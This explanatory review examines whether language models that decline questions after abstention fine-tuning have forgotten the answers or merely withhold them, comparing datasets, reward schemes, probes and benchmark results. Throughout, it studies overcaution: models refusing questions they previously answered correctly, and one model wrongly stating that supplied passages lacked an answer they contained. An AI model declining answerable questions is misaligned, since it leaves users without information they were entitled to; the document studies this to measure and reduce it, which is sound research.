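# Are known answers forgotten or withheld after abstention fine-tuning?

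## What does abstention fine-tuning do, and when does a model count as knowing an answer?

Abstention fine-tuning is further training that teaches a language model to reply "I don't know", or similar, when it cannot answer a question reliably. Language models write by predicting text piece by piece, and they produce fluent answers whether or not their earlier training supplied the fact. Researchers call the made-up answers hallucinations, and abstention fine-tuning is a common remedy. However, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Purging the Gray Zone* that it can make a model decline questions it previously answered correctly, even though they propose an improved version of the method.

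*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) uses the question "Who was the first president of the USA?" as an illustration. Suppose a model replies "George Washington" in nine samples out of ten, but after a developer fine-tunes it to abstain, it replies that it is not sure. This example is invented, but the pattern is real. Either of two changes in the model could produce this same reply. One is suppression, in which the model can still produce or represent the answer, but its tendency to abstain keeps the answer out of the reply. The other is loss, in which the model can no longer produce or represent the answer any better than a model that never learned it.

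Models also decline for reasons unrelated to knowledge. In a safety refusal, a model declines because answering would be harmful. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) show the difference with a harmless trivia question: who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony? (Cleopatra.) They altered the activations of three open models, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it produces a reply. When they pushed Google's Gemma 3 toward abstention, it replied that this was a trick question. When they pushed it toward safety refusal, it objected that the request was sexually suggestive. Other questions have no answer. *AgentAbstain* (2026), following earlier work by Wen and colleagues, separates whether a question is answerable, whether the model can answer it, and whether it should. Training on trivia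 questions concerns whether the model can answer.

People usually decide what counts as harmful, as Yang and colleagues note, whereas what counts as known depends on the particular model. A developer therefore cannot write the training set in advance and has to build it from the model's own replies.

### Building the training set

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, built such a set, which they call an "Idk" (I don't know) dataset, for the small open chat model Llama-2-7b-chat. They asked the model each question from TriviaQA, a large public collection of trivia questions with reference answers, ten times, sampling randomly so that the replies could differ. They counted a reply as correct if it contained the reference answer, a crude check that agrees with human graders about 90% of the time on a subset of TriviaQA. The share of correct replies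 among the ten is the question's prior success rate, meaning its rate before abstention fine-tuning.

A question counts as known if its success rate reaches a set threshold, and the training target is then one of the model's own correct replies. If the rate falls short, the target is a fixed template that describes the question as "beyond the scope of my knowledge". Applying this rule to all of TriviaQA's usable questions gave 78,899 examples for training, 8,763 for validation and 11,313 for testing.

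On known questions, the model trains on its own correct answers. The procedure replaces its other answers with the abstention template, including some that were right. It supplies no new facts and never deliberately replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

How many questions count as known depends on the threshold. Suppose the model answers a question correctly seven times in ten. At a threshold of 0.5, the question is known, and the model trains on one of its seven correct replies. At 1.0, the default of Cheng and colleagues, the same question gets the template, even though the model hasn't changed. The George Washington question, which the model answers correctly nine times in ten, also counts as unknown at 1.0, so a later "I'm not sure" would be what the developer trained for. At this threshold, 45% of the test questions counted as known.

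One of their experiments makes this arbitrary threshold adjustable. They pooled ten versions of the dataset, with thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0, and put an instruction before each question stating how confident the model should be in its knowledge. The seven-in-ten question appears with an answer in seven versions and with the template in the three strictest. After training, a user can make the model more or less cautious by changing the instruction.

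A training set made for one model works poorly for another. Training Llama-2-7b-chat on labels from Mistral and Baichuan reduced the share of test questions it answered correctly from 28.6% to 18.4% and 8.9%, respectively. Those sets also contained many "I don't know" targets, which probably explains part of the drop.

### Three ways of training on it

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the target reply to each question more probable, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). For a reply of *N* tokens, it minimises −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(token | question, earlier tokens). The same formula applies to answers and abstention templates, with no separate penalty for abstaining on a known question.

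Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same question, one better and one worse, and makes the better reply more probable relative to the worse one. Cheng and colleagues first ran supervised fine-tuning on half of their data, then sampled replies from the resulting model on the other half. They ranked a correct answer above "I don't know" for known questions, and "I don't know" above the model's wrong answer for unknown ones.

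In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies instead of copying a target, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) replaces the −1 with an adjustable penalty −λ, which links the scoring to the success-rate threshold. If a model is right with probability *p*, answering scores *p* − (1 − *p*)λ on average, and abstaining scores 0. Answering therefore scores higher on average only when *p* exceeds λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is one half when λ = 1 and about 0.99 when λ = 100, the value the paper suggests for medical diagnosis. For the seven-in-ten question, answering scores higher on average than abstaining as long as λ is below 7/3.

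Training may not find that ideal policy. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that models trained with fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1 came to abstain on nearly every question. They attribute this to the model learning by comparing several replies to the same question. Early in training, they argue, many of these groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining earns the highest reward. The same rewards barely lowered the accuracy of Wei and colleagues' Llama model, which averaged 31.0% without retrieved documents after training, compared with 32.1% before.

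Very little training can greatly change a model's tendency to abstain while preserving most of its underlying ability. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, updated the reasoning model Qwen3-4B ten times on a single problem, about the cost of a payphone call with the initial rate left out. Its success on unanswerable problems rose from 47.0% to 86.1%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. These unanswerable problems lacked a premise, and the model's reasoning often identified the gap even before training, so the result may not carry over to questions where the model lacks the relevant fact.

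### What can happen to a question

After training, each question has one of four possible outcomes. The model may know the answer and give it, or know the answer and decline, which is a false abstention. It may also not know the answer and decline, as intended, or not know it and answer wrongly, which is the hallucination that the training was supposed to prevent. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) call false abstention over-refusal in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, and Yang and colleagues call it over-conservativeness.

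Some responses do not fit neatly into the four categories. Cheng and colleagues classify every wrong answer as "doesn't know and answers wrongly", even when the question was known, and every correct answer as "knows and answers", even when the success rate was below the threshold. An and colleagues add a fifth category for known questions that the trained model gets wrong. Yang and colleagues, who compare each reply before and after training, also treat this case separately. They attribute it to catastrophic forgetting, the damage that further training can do to earlier abilities, and do not count it as excessive caution.

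But forgetting can lead to an abstention rather than a wrong answer. If a model has lost an answer and has learned to abstain when it is unsure, it will correctly abstain, and the question will be counted as a false abstention along with questions whose answers the model is only withholding. False abstentions make up about 19% of all test questions for Llama-2-7b-chat after supervised fine-tuning, but this count doesn't distinguish suppressed answers from lost ones.

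### Degrees of knowing

Whether an abstention counts as false depends on the definition of "known", and researchers use very different definitions when they label questions for training.

| Work | Replies sampled | Known if | A question answered correctly 7 times in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 10 | all are correct | unknown |
| Yang and colleagues | 10 | at least one is correct | known |
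| Wei and colleagues, supervised baseline | 256 | at least one is correct | almost certainly known |
| Gao and colleagues | a fresh group at each training step | at least one is correct | very likely known |
| An and colleagues | 1 | it is correct | known if that one reply is right |

Chance also affects the results of these tests. If a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.9, all ten replies will be right only about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), so the strict test misses most such questions. The lenient tests can pass questions the model rarely gets right. A model that is right one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one correct answer in ten tries, and one that is right one time in a hundred has about a 92% chance in 256 tries. Some of those correct answers are lucky guesses, which An and colleagues count among the main sources of noise in the labels.

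All of this assumes a single wording of the question. Yang and colleagues point out that rephrasing a question can make a model fail where it would otherwise succeed. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by testing each claim with five differently worded questions and two replies to each. It treats the claim as known if at least two of the questions elicit it and no more than two produce a contradiction. This seems closer to what people ordinarily mean by knowing something, though it still imposes a cut-off on a matter of degree.

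Correctness isn't exactly the same as stored belief either. Yang and colleagues imagine a model trained on texts in which Abraham Lincoln was the first president. Asked who the first president was, it might reply "Lincoln" ten times out of ten, for a success rate of zero. The usual tests would classify the question as unknown, although the model has a stable answer to it.

So far, "knowing" has meant producing the right answer. A looser standard also counts cases where a model ranks the right answer above wrong ones without ever producing it. This standard matters when looking for answers inside a model that abstains. A model might also have an answer without any usable sign that it does, which Cheng and colleagues call an "unknown known".

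An and colleagues looked for that sign with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal activations. One version of their probe takes the activations at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, and predicts whether the answer will be correct. The probe draws a boundary between questions the model will answer correctly and those it won't. It predicts well for questions far from the boundary, but for questions close to it, its score for telling the two groups apart drops below 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing. Awareness therefore seems to be a matter of degree too. However, a probe can find information in the activations that the model does not use when it replies.

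Why the model declines to answer the question about the first president matters mainly to whoever has to repair the model. If the answer is only suppressed, a different prompt or a little further training on other questions might restore it and many other answers. If it is lost, someone has to teach the model each fact again, and fine-tuning is a poor way to do that. Becker and colleagues note that models need extensive evidence to learn a new fact reliably, and that the fine-tuning stage is comparatively small.

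Re-teaching can also backfire. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on reference answers to 8,000 questions, about a quarter of which it was unlikely to know. On 1,000 easy questions that it had answered correctly before fine-tuning, its accuracy fell to 87.7%. They suspect that training a model to give answers it doesn't know teaches it to make things up. If so, restoring lost answers this way risks bringing back the hallucinations that abstention training was meant to reduce.

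## How can a forgotten answer be told apart from a withheld one?

A single "I'm not sure" is equally consistent with a withheld answer and a forgotten one. Sampling many replies to the same question is more useful, because a model that usually abstains will still answer occasionally. Those answers should be accurate if the model has kept the knowledge and inaccurate if it has lost it. A deliberately crude toy model, not taken from any published paper, makes this idea exact.

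Suppose the only effect of training is that the model abstains with probability *g* before each reply, and otherwise replies exactly as it did before. Every answer, right or wrong, then has (1 − *g*) times its old probability. If *g* = 0.95, a thousand replies to the George Washington question, which had a success rate *p* of 0.9 before training, would contain on average 950 abstentions, 45 correct answers and 5 wrong names.

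Of the 50 replies that aren't abstentions, 45 are right, which is still 0.9. This share is the model's accuracy when answering, and it doesn't depend on *g*, because (1 − *g*)*p* / (1 − *g*) = *p*. But if training has damaged the model's knowledge of the fact, accuracy when answering drops to some lower value *r*. In the worst case, *r* is the accuracy that a model that never learned the fact would get by guessing.

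### Why asking again proves little

The obvious test is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and see whether it ever gives the right answer. If the model abstains with probability *g* and is correct with probability *r* when it does answer, the chance of at least one correct answer in *n* independent samples is 1 − [1 − (1 − *g*)*r*]^*n*. If nothing is lost in fine-tuning, *r* equals *p*, the probability of a correct answer before fine-tuning.

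| Chance of abstaining (*g*) | Accuracy when answering | One sample is correct | At least one of 10 | At least one of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 (nothing lost) | 0.045 | 37% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 0.3 (partly lost) | 0.015 | 14% | 53% |
| 0.999 | 0.9 (nothing lost) | 0.0009 | 1% | 4% |

Even with 50 samples, the badly damaged answer appears more often than not. If the tendency to abstain is strong enough, the right answer almost never appears even though the model has lost nothing, so failing to find it by resampling does not show that it was forgotten.

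Accuracy when answering is the better measure because it uses only the answers, and abstentions carry no information about *r*. If the samples contain *A* abstentions, *C* correct answers and *W* wrong ones, the probability of that sequence is *g*^*A* (1 − *g*)^(*C*+*W*) × *r*^*C* (1 − *r*)^*W*. Abstentions affect only the part before the multiplication sign, which doesn't depend on *r*, so fifty in a row are strong evidence about *g* but don't help to estimate *r*. Answers do help, since a correct one is three times as likely at *r* = 0.9 as at *r* = 0.3, and a wrong one is seven times as likely at 0.3 as at 0.9.

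Sampling can miss an answer even without abstention training. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that five samples miss an answer of probability 0.05 about 77% of the time. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 samples per question from three open models. For 9% of the questions, the right answer never appeared, yet a probe ranked it above every wrong candidate.

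### Where accuracy when answering can mislead

The first difficulty is getting enough answers. At *g* = 0.95, fifty samples per question yield only two or three answers, so a researcher will usually want to pool questions. Two hundred questions with fifty samples each would give about 500 answers, of which 450 would be right if nothing had been lost and 150 if accuracy when answering had fallen to 0.3. A difference that large is very unlikely to arise by chance.

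But pooling gives more weight to questions the model answers more often. Suppose 100 of the questions are suppressed, with *g* = 0.9 and accuracy still at 0.9. The model has lost the other 100, abstains on them 99% of the time, and gets one in ten right when it does answer. The suppressed questions supply 500 answers, 450 of them right, and the lost ones supply 50, with 5 right. Pooled accuracy is 83%, even though the model has lost half the facts. The Llama-2-7b-chat model that Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned also scores 83% when it answers (28.57% of all test questions right, 6.00% wrong). We can learn little from that figure about the known questions it declined.

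Miscounting abstentions can cause the opposite error, making withheld answers look forgotten. In one reply format that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested, models declared an abstention in the first sentence of 12.7% of replies and abstained without declaring it there in another 7.7%. For three of the models, nearly all abstentions were undeclared. A grader that checks only the first sentence would count these as wrong answers. In the Washington example, a grader that missed one abstention in twenty would turn 47.5 abstentions per thousand replies into errors, and measured accuracy when answering would fall from 0.9 to 0.46.

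Assuming that *g* is constant is also too simple, because models tend to abstain when they are less confident. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 hard factual questions with four options each, and it got 63.7% right. When they added an option to abstain, the model took it 56.6% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose to 69.1%. Its weights were unchanged, so it can't have gained or lost knowledge. Its probability of answering rose gradually with its confidence, which was measured beforehand, and reached 50% at a confidence of about 77%.

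Selective abstention can hide a partial loss of knowledge. Suppose a model's underlying success rate on a question drops from 0.9 to 0.6, and it abstains 95% of the time when it would have been right and 99% of the time when it would have been wrong. Its accuracy when it answers is then 0.88, almost what it was before training. In theory, selective abstention can also lower accuracy when nothing has been forgotten. If the success rate stayed at 0.9 but the model abstained on 99% of its right answers and only 80% of its wrong ones, its accuracy when it answers would be 0.31. This seems unlikely if the model's confidence is at all useful for predicting whether it is right, but we can't rule it out from accuracy alone.

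Signal detection theory makes a related distinction between sensitivity, which is how well an observer tells two kinds of case apart, and the criterion, which is how much evidence the observer needs before responding. Suppression resembles a stricter criterion. If a model answers a share *H* of known questions and a share *F* of unknown ones, its sensitivity is *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and its criterion is −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], where *z* is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

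Training can move the criterion without much change in sensitivity. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a particular tool made sense in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. They made four models readier to say yes by training each to imitate a copy of itself whose activations they had altered, and sensitivity did not change significantly. Ordinary supervised training on the correct labels changed both sensitivity and the criterion. *AgentAbstain* contains a similar case among commercial models. From one DeepSeek generation to the next, sensitivity barely moved (1.27 to 1.32), while the criterion shifted clearly toward acting (0.49 to 0.76).

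Sensitivity here measures how well a model distinguishes known questions from unknown ones, so it could fall even if the model had forgotten no answers.

### When the answer is neither withheld nor gone

Real training may suppress some answers, damage others and do some of both to the rest. It may also hide an answer in a way unrelated to abstaining. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on invented biographies and then fine-tuned it on new people only. When the new facts resembled only one part of the old material, recall of the other part collapsed, partly recovered without the model seeing those biographies again, and then slowly declined.

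The proposed explanation combines two processes. Learning the new facts pushes the internal representations of all the old ones in a common direction, so the model gives the new people's answers instead of the old ones, though the differences between the old facts stay mostly intact. This shift later shrinks, and the old answers come back. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact accumulate and cause the lasting decline. A researcher who measured accuracy on answered questions during the collapse would see a steep fall and might conclude that the facts were gone.

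In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found another mismatch between what models represent and what they answer. Probes could tell from the activations of open models whether a person or an AI had written a German text. But the models did not separate the two well in their answers, and often rated the human texts as more AI-like than the AI ones. A general reluctance to answer "AI" could not cause this, since it would affect the ratings of all the texts alike.

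If the model's accuracy when it answers holds steady on each question, and abstention isn't filtering out the wrong answers, the model has very probably kept the fact. A drop in accuracy is less conclusive, because the model may have lost the fact or may be retrieving it incorrectly, and other measurements are needed to tell which.

### What each hypothesis predicts

A never-known question is one whose answer the model did not know even before abstention fine-tuning. These questions serve as a baseline for judging whether the model has lost answers it once knew. Forced answering removes the option to abstain. Steering here means adding a direction to the model's activations, or subtracting one, to make the model abstain less.

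| Measurement | If the answer is only suppressed | If the answer is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Right answers appear at a rate of (1 − *g*)*p*, perhaps too rarely to see; accuracy when answering stays near *p* | Any answers are right about as often as on never-known questions |
| Changed prompts | Wording that discourages abstention brings back mostly right answers | The same wording brings out mostly wrong answers |
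| Forced answering | Accuracy is close to what it was in the same format before training | Accuracy is close to that on never-known questions |
| Probes | A probe picks out the right answer about as well as before training | A probe does no better than on never-known questions |
| Steering | The model abstains less, and most of the new answers are right | The model abstains less, and most of the new answers are wrong |
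| Recovery training on other questions | Right answers return on questions that the training left out | The model answers more of those questions, mostly wrongly |

Partial loss should give values in between. If suppression depends on confidence, the answers that come back first, under light pressure, should be the ones the model was surest of, and accuracy should fall as more return. Kumaran and colleagues saw something similar when they steered Gemma 3, which had no special abstention training, from low to high confidence. The share of questions it answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, while its accuracy on those it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%.

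A success is usually stronger evidence than a failure in these tests. A test may fail to recover an answer just because the prompt was weak, the probe was at the wrong layer, or the push was in the wrong direction.

### Guessing, and questions the model never knew

A model that is forced to answer will sometimes be right by chance. If it knows a share *k* of the questions and guesses at random among *m* options on the rest, it scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu et al., 2025) reports about 66% accuracy on true-or-false reasoning problems that models had previously marked "Unknown". By this formula, the models could solve about a third of these problems and guessed on the rest.

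However, guessing is rarely blind, because a model may prefer option A or rule out a silly option without knowing the right one. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) controls for position preference by rotating the options and counting a question as known only if the model answers correctly in every rotation. With four options, a blind guesser would do this on about one question in 256, and a model that always chose A would never do it. On questions the model did not know, Dingeto's probe picked the right option 28% to 40% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% for blind guessing. A probe score of 0.38 on withheld answers might therefore be no evidence that the model knows them.

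A score far below chance is also suspicious. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* that a model which reliably ranks the right answer last still has information about it, since anyone could find the answer by reversing the ranking. Their method for unlearning, which is training that aims to remove chosen facts from a model, seems open to this objection. It cut one model's multiple-choice accuracy on the targeted facts from 49.17% to 1.67%, far below chance on any ordinary test. Unless the model was not choosing any of the options, it had probably learned to avoid the right answer.

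The ideal comparison is a second model trained from scratch without the fact, but this is rarely affordable. A researcher can instead use questions whose answers the original model never knew. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) compares questions about invented entities, which no model can have read about, with questions about Harry Potter. The model can't know the answers about invented entities, but their names are also unfamiliar, so a measurement might separate the two groups by familiarity alone. Real questions that the original model always got wrong are a closer match, though it may have half known a few of the answers.

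Free-form answers need the same comparison, especially when researchers count one correct answer in many tries as a success. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about which bus route replaces route 666 to Hel in Poland, and the answer is 669. A model retrained without the relevant article still produced 669 in at least one of 64 samples, presumably because a number close to 666 is a natural guess.

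*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) counts knowledge as accessible if any of 30 paraphrases, or any of several instructions and sampling settings, elicits a correct reply. This is a reasonable way to search for hidden answers, but lucky guesses can also pass the test. A model that guesses an answer correctly 2% of the time has a 45% chance of producing it at least once in 30 independent tries. The success rate is therefore evidence of knowledge only to the extent that it exceeds the rate on questions whose answers the model never knew.

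### Questions that only looked known

Luck also affects the baseline. A question that the model answers correctly 90% of the time has a 35% chance of passing the ten-out-of-ten test, and if it passes, its measured success rate is 100%. If a researcher asks the model such questions again before fine-tuning, it will still get them right only 90% of the time. Using 100% as the baseline therefore shows a ten-point loss that training didn't cause. Researchers can avoid this error by selecting the known questions with one batch of samples and measuring their success rate before training with another.

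The sampling method should also stay the same. Cheng and colleagues used randomly sampled answers to label questions, but tested most of their trained models with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. If a model gives a correct short answer in 60% of random samples, greedy decoding would probably produce it every time. Measured accuracy could therefore rise or fall even if the model had not changed.

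### Tests that supply the answer themselves

A probe learns from labelled examples, and it may learn the facts in them along with the task. If "George Washington" appears among its correct examples, it can score well on a question with that answer whether or not the model still knows it. Gekhman and colleagues therefore trained their probe on different questions and made sure these did not give away the test facts. They also had it rank the candidate answers to a single question. Judging answers one at a time is a weaker test of knowledge, because a model can represent that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one.

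Probes may also detect something other than knowledge. Dingeto describes one that scored 0.985 by detecting which option the model was about to output. Its score fell to chance when the recognised answer and the output differed. In abstaining models, a probe could similarly detect the coming "I don't know". Researchers should also fit a new probe to the trained model, since a common shift like the one Palit and colleagues describe could break an old probe even if the model still encodes the fact.

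Steering a model in any direction can change its answer when two answers are nearly tied. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models toward "unknown" on questions where the model's main answer was wrong but at least one of five samples was right. This corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of the wrong answers. Random directions with the same side effect on unrelated text did about as well, correcting 6%, 6% and 9%, so they do not regard the corrections as retrieval of facts. They also found that the direction that best detects a concept is not the one that best changes it, so failing to recover an answer by steering along a probe's direction is weak evidence that the model has forgotten it.

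Recovery training carries the most obvious risk because it can reteach a forgotten fact. The training data has to exclude the test questions and any closely related ones, since a question about Martha Washington's husband could reteach the model who the first president was. The test should also include questions whose answers the model never knew, to show how many right answers come from the model guessing more often after the training.

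How quickly a fact comes back during further training is harder to interpret. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) examines whether a model learns facts more easily in fine-tuning if it already gets them right at least once in 50 samples. If it does, a half-forgotten fact could also return quickly, because the model would relearn it easily. This problem mostly disappears when the further training contains nothing about the fact, since the answer can then return only if some trace of it remained in the weights. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that supposedly erased knowledge resurfaced after fine-tuning on unrelated data, though in networks smaller than those in practical use.

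## How many known answers does a model decline after training?

In an early count by Cheng and colleagues, Llama-2-7b-chat declined about 43% of the TriviaQA test questions it had known before supervised fine-tuning, or nearly 2,200 questions. The model had known 45.05% of the test questions, by a strict threshold of ten right answers out of ten. After training, it declined known questions amounting to 19.24% of the whole test set. The model dates from 2023, so the figures are mainly of historical interest now, but they are unusually complete.

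Wrong answers explain much less of the shortfall. They made up 6.00% of the test set, and some were answers to unknown questions. The model attempted known questions amounting to 25.81% of the test set (45.05 − 19.24). Even if all the wrong answers were to known questions, the model was right on at least 77% of the known questions it attempted.

The model learned to tell the two groups apart to some extent, since it declined 84% of the unknown questions. But "unknown" here includes questions it had answered correctly nine times out of ten. Yang and colleagues asked the same starting model nearly the same questions once each, and it got 69.07% right. They graded the answers differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many questions fail the ten-out-of-ten test even though the model usually gets them right. Declining one of those counts as correct, so the 19.24% leaves out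 many answers that a user would have wanted.

The problem also appeared outside the trivia collection used in training. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the starting model knew 24.65% of the answers, and the trained model answered 15.93% of the questions correctly. Even if the starting model knew all of those answers, the trained model declined or missed about 35% of the known questions.

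### Larger models and borrowed labels

Cheng and colleagues repeated the training with larger versions of Llama 2. The table below shows these runs alongside their runs with labels taken from other models. The first three numeric columns are percentages of all test questions.

| Model trained, and source of the labels | Right answers | Known but declined | Wrong answers | Share of known questions declined |
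|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, its own labels | 28.57 | 19.24 | 6.00 | 43% |
| 13B, its own labels | 33.92 | 17.45 | 7.20 | 30–39% |
| 70B, its own labels | 57.78 | 10.78 | 8.66 | 14–24% |
| 7B, labels from Mistral | 18.35 | 27.68 | 3.31 | 61% |
| 7B, labels from Baichuan | 8.85 | 36.37 | 1.71 | 81% |

"7B" means seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The last column is calculated from the others. For the larger models it gives a range, because the number of questions they knew can only be bounded. They knew more than the 7B model's 45.05%, which sets the upper end of each range. They knew at most the questions they answered plus the known ones they declined, which sets the lower end. The two ranges and the 7B figure don't overlap, so the larger models declined a smaller share of what they knew than the 7B model did.

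Some of the 70B model's advantage may come from how the researchers chose which saved copy of each model to use. For the smaller models, they saved a copy after each pass through the data and used the one that did best on separate validation questions. For the 70B model, they used the last copy, because the copy with the lowest validation error tended to decline many known questions. So the number of false abstentions can vary a good deal within one training run.

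The bottom two rows show a bigger effect. All three 7B models started with identical weights and therefore identical knowledge, yet one declined 43% of its known questions and another 81%. The model trained on Baichuan's labels answered 10.56% of the test questions, compared with 34.57% for the model trained on its own labels. Accuracy on answered questions barely changed, at 83% with the model's own labels, 85% with Mistral's and 84% with Baichuan's, although the remaining answers may be the ones the model was most confident in.

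### A newer comparison

In October 2026, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro ran a similar before-and-after comparison in *DECLINECRAFT*. Their benchmark has 700 answerable questions about the video game Minecraft and 300 about features added later. A search system gives the model five passages from an older copy of the Minecraft wiki, and the model may also use its own knowledge. The model should abstain on the 300 questions about later features because neither source covers them.

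Trust-Align 3B and 7B are versions of the open model Qwen2.5 that other researchers trained on preference pairs to answer only from retrieved documents and otherwise abstain. The 3B model acknowledged that it lacked the answer on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for its starting model, and the 7B model did so on 89.7%, up from 57.0%. But each also declined more than half of the answerable questions.

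Most of the lost accuracy comes from those abstentions. The 3B model declined 395 of the 700 answerable questions. Its starting model had averaged 43.2% on the same 395, or about 171 right answers, which is 24.4% of 700. Overall accuracy fell by 26.4 points, from 49.1% to 22.7%, so the declined questions account for 24.4 of the 26.4 points. The same calculation for the 7B model gives 30.0 of 33.4 points.

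| | Trust-Align 3B | Trust-Align 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 700, before and after | 49.1% → 22.7% | 57.9% → 24.5% |
| Questions declined after training | 395 | 401 |
| Starting model's accuracy on the declined questions | 43.2% | 52.4% |
| Accuracy lost through declined questions | 24.4 points | 30.0 points |
| Accuracy on the attempted questions, before and after | 56.7% → 52.2% | 65.3% → 57.4% |

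By this measure, both models declined to answer about half of the questions their starting models got right, slightly more than the 43% for Llama-2-7b-chat. The standards differ, though. Thakur and colleagues asked each question once and gave half marks for partly correct answers, so their figure includes questions the starting model might have failed on a second try.

The last row of the table is where damage would show. Thakur and colleagues describe the trained models as about as accurate as their starting models on the questions they attempt, with 52.2% for the smaller trained model against 50.3% for its starting model, and 57.4% against 60.5% for the larger pair. However, the starting models' figures cover nearly all 700 questions, including the harder ones that the trained models declined. When both are compared on only the questions that the trained models attempted, the trained models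 are 4.5 and 7.9 points less accurate. With about 300 questions in each comparison, chance could explain part of these gaps, but some real damage seems likely, especially in the 7B model.

These withheld answers do not depend on memory alone. The search system found the passage containing the answer for 91% of the answerable questions. The 27 other models that Thakur and colleagues tested relied heavily on such passages, averaging 68.5% with them and 24.3% without them across their various settings. A model cannot forget a passage it has been given, although it can become worse at finding or using the answer in it.

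In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model outside the fine-tuning comparison, was asked which creature would make an attacking cave spider run away. The first passage stated that cave spiders are scared of armadillos, but the model replied that the passages did not contain the answer.

Trust-Align also trained the models to abstain whenever the documents lack the answer, even if they could answer from memory, which is a stricter rule than the benchmark's. But the search missed the relevant passage for only about 63 questions, so this rule can't explain most of the 395 abstentions. The declined questions weren't unusually hard either, since the other models averaged 65.7% on them, close to their 68.5% overall.

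The third fine-tuned model shows how much the wording of a prompt can contribute to false abstention. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with supervised examples and then reinforcement learning, and tried to discourage false abstention directly. On an answerable problem, the reward is +1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know", so any guess scores better than abstaining. The model learns abstention from the roughly 30% of problems that are unanswerable, where abstaining earns 0.3 and correctly explaining what is missing earns another 0.7.

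Abstain-R1 attempted 73.1% of the answerable Minecraft questions. Judging from its scores, the starting model attempted about 98% with the benchmark's ordinary prompt. But Abstain-R1 uses its own prompt, and when Thakur and colleagues gave that prompt to the starting model, it attempted only 75.9%. The prompt therefore accounts for most of the false abstention that training appeared to cause.

### Gentler training and stated confidence

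Yang and colleagues measure false abstention with an over-conservativeness score, the percentage of questions the model answered correctly before training that it declines afterwards. The model replies to each question once before training and once after. For Llama-2-7b-chat, one version of their training gave a score of 11.43%, far below the 43% that Cheng and colleagues' figures imply for the same starting model. Yang and colleagues also use a looser standard for "known", which one would expect to increase abstentions.

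The two training recipes differ in many ways. Cheng and colleagues trained on their examples up to ten times and set the strictest threshold. Yang and colleagues used 8,000 examples, about a tenth as many, balanced them between known and unknown, and set the most lenient threshold. Their learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, was a hundred times smaller. We can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered most, but false abstention clearly depends heavily on the recipe. Yang and colleagues also found that raising their threshold made the model decline more known questions.

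The simplest version trains the model on plain answers and abstentions. Two others add a statement of confidence to each answer, based on the model's prior success rate. One uses a percentage, as in "I'm about 90% confident", and the other uses words, from "I'm really not sure about this" to "I'm absolutely certain". A fourth version trains on all ten samples and replaces each wrong one with an abstention, so a question the model answered correctly nine times in ten appears with nine answers and one "I don't know".

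They tested these versions on the 13B model using several kinds of question. One set has 1,000 easy questions that the starting model wrote and answered correctly. Another has 1,000 questions about who wrote particular scientific papers from 2023, which the model could not have known. The table shows the percentage of each set that the model declined. The third column leaves out questions that the model got right only after training.

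| Training | Easy questions, right before | TriviaQA, right before | TriviaQA, not right before | Authors of 2023 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt allowing abstention | 1.5 | 12.5 | 33.8 | 28.9 |
| Plain answers and abstentions | 8.0 | 9.9 | 47.7 | 34.2 |
| Confidence as a percentage | 5.1 | 12.4 | 61.1 | 87.3 |
| Confidence in words | 3.6 | 10.7 | 58.9 | 79.9 |
| All ten samples | 9.4 | 15.9 | 67.7 | 86.2 |

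The confidence versions do best overall. Compared with plain training, they decline far more of the impossible questions and fewer of the easy ones, but produce slightly more false abstentions on TriviaQA. Training on all ten samples makes the model more cautious with known questions, as expected from its examples. If a model learned the proportions in those examples exactly and always gave the more common kind of reply, it would abstain whenever its success rate was below one half, whereas plain training teaches it to abstain only below one in ten.

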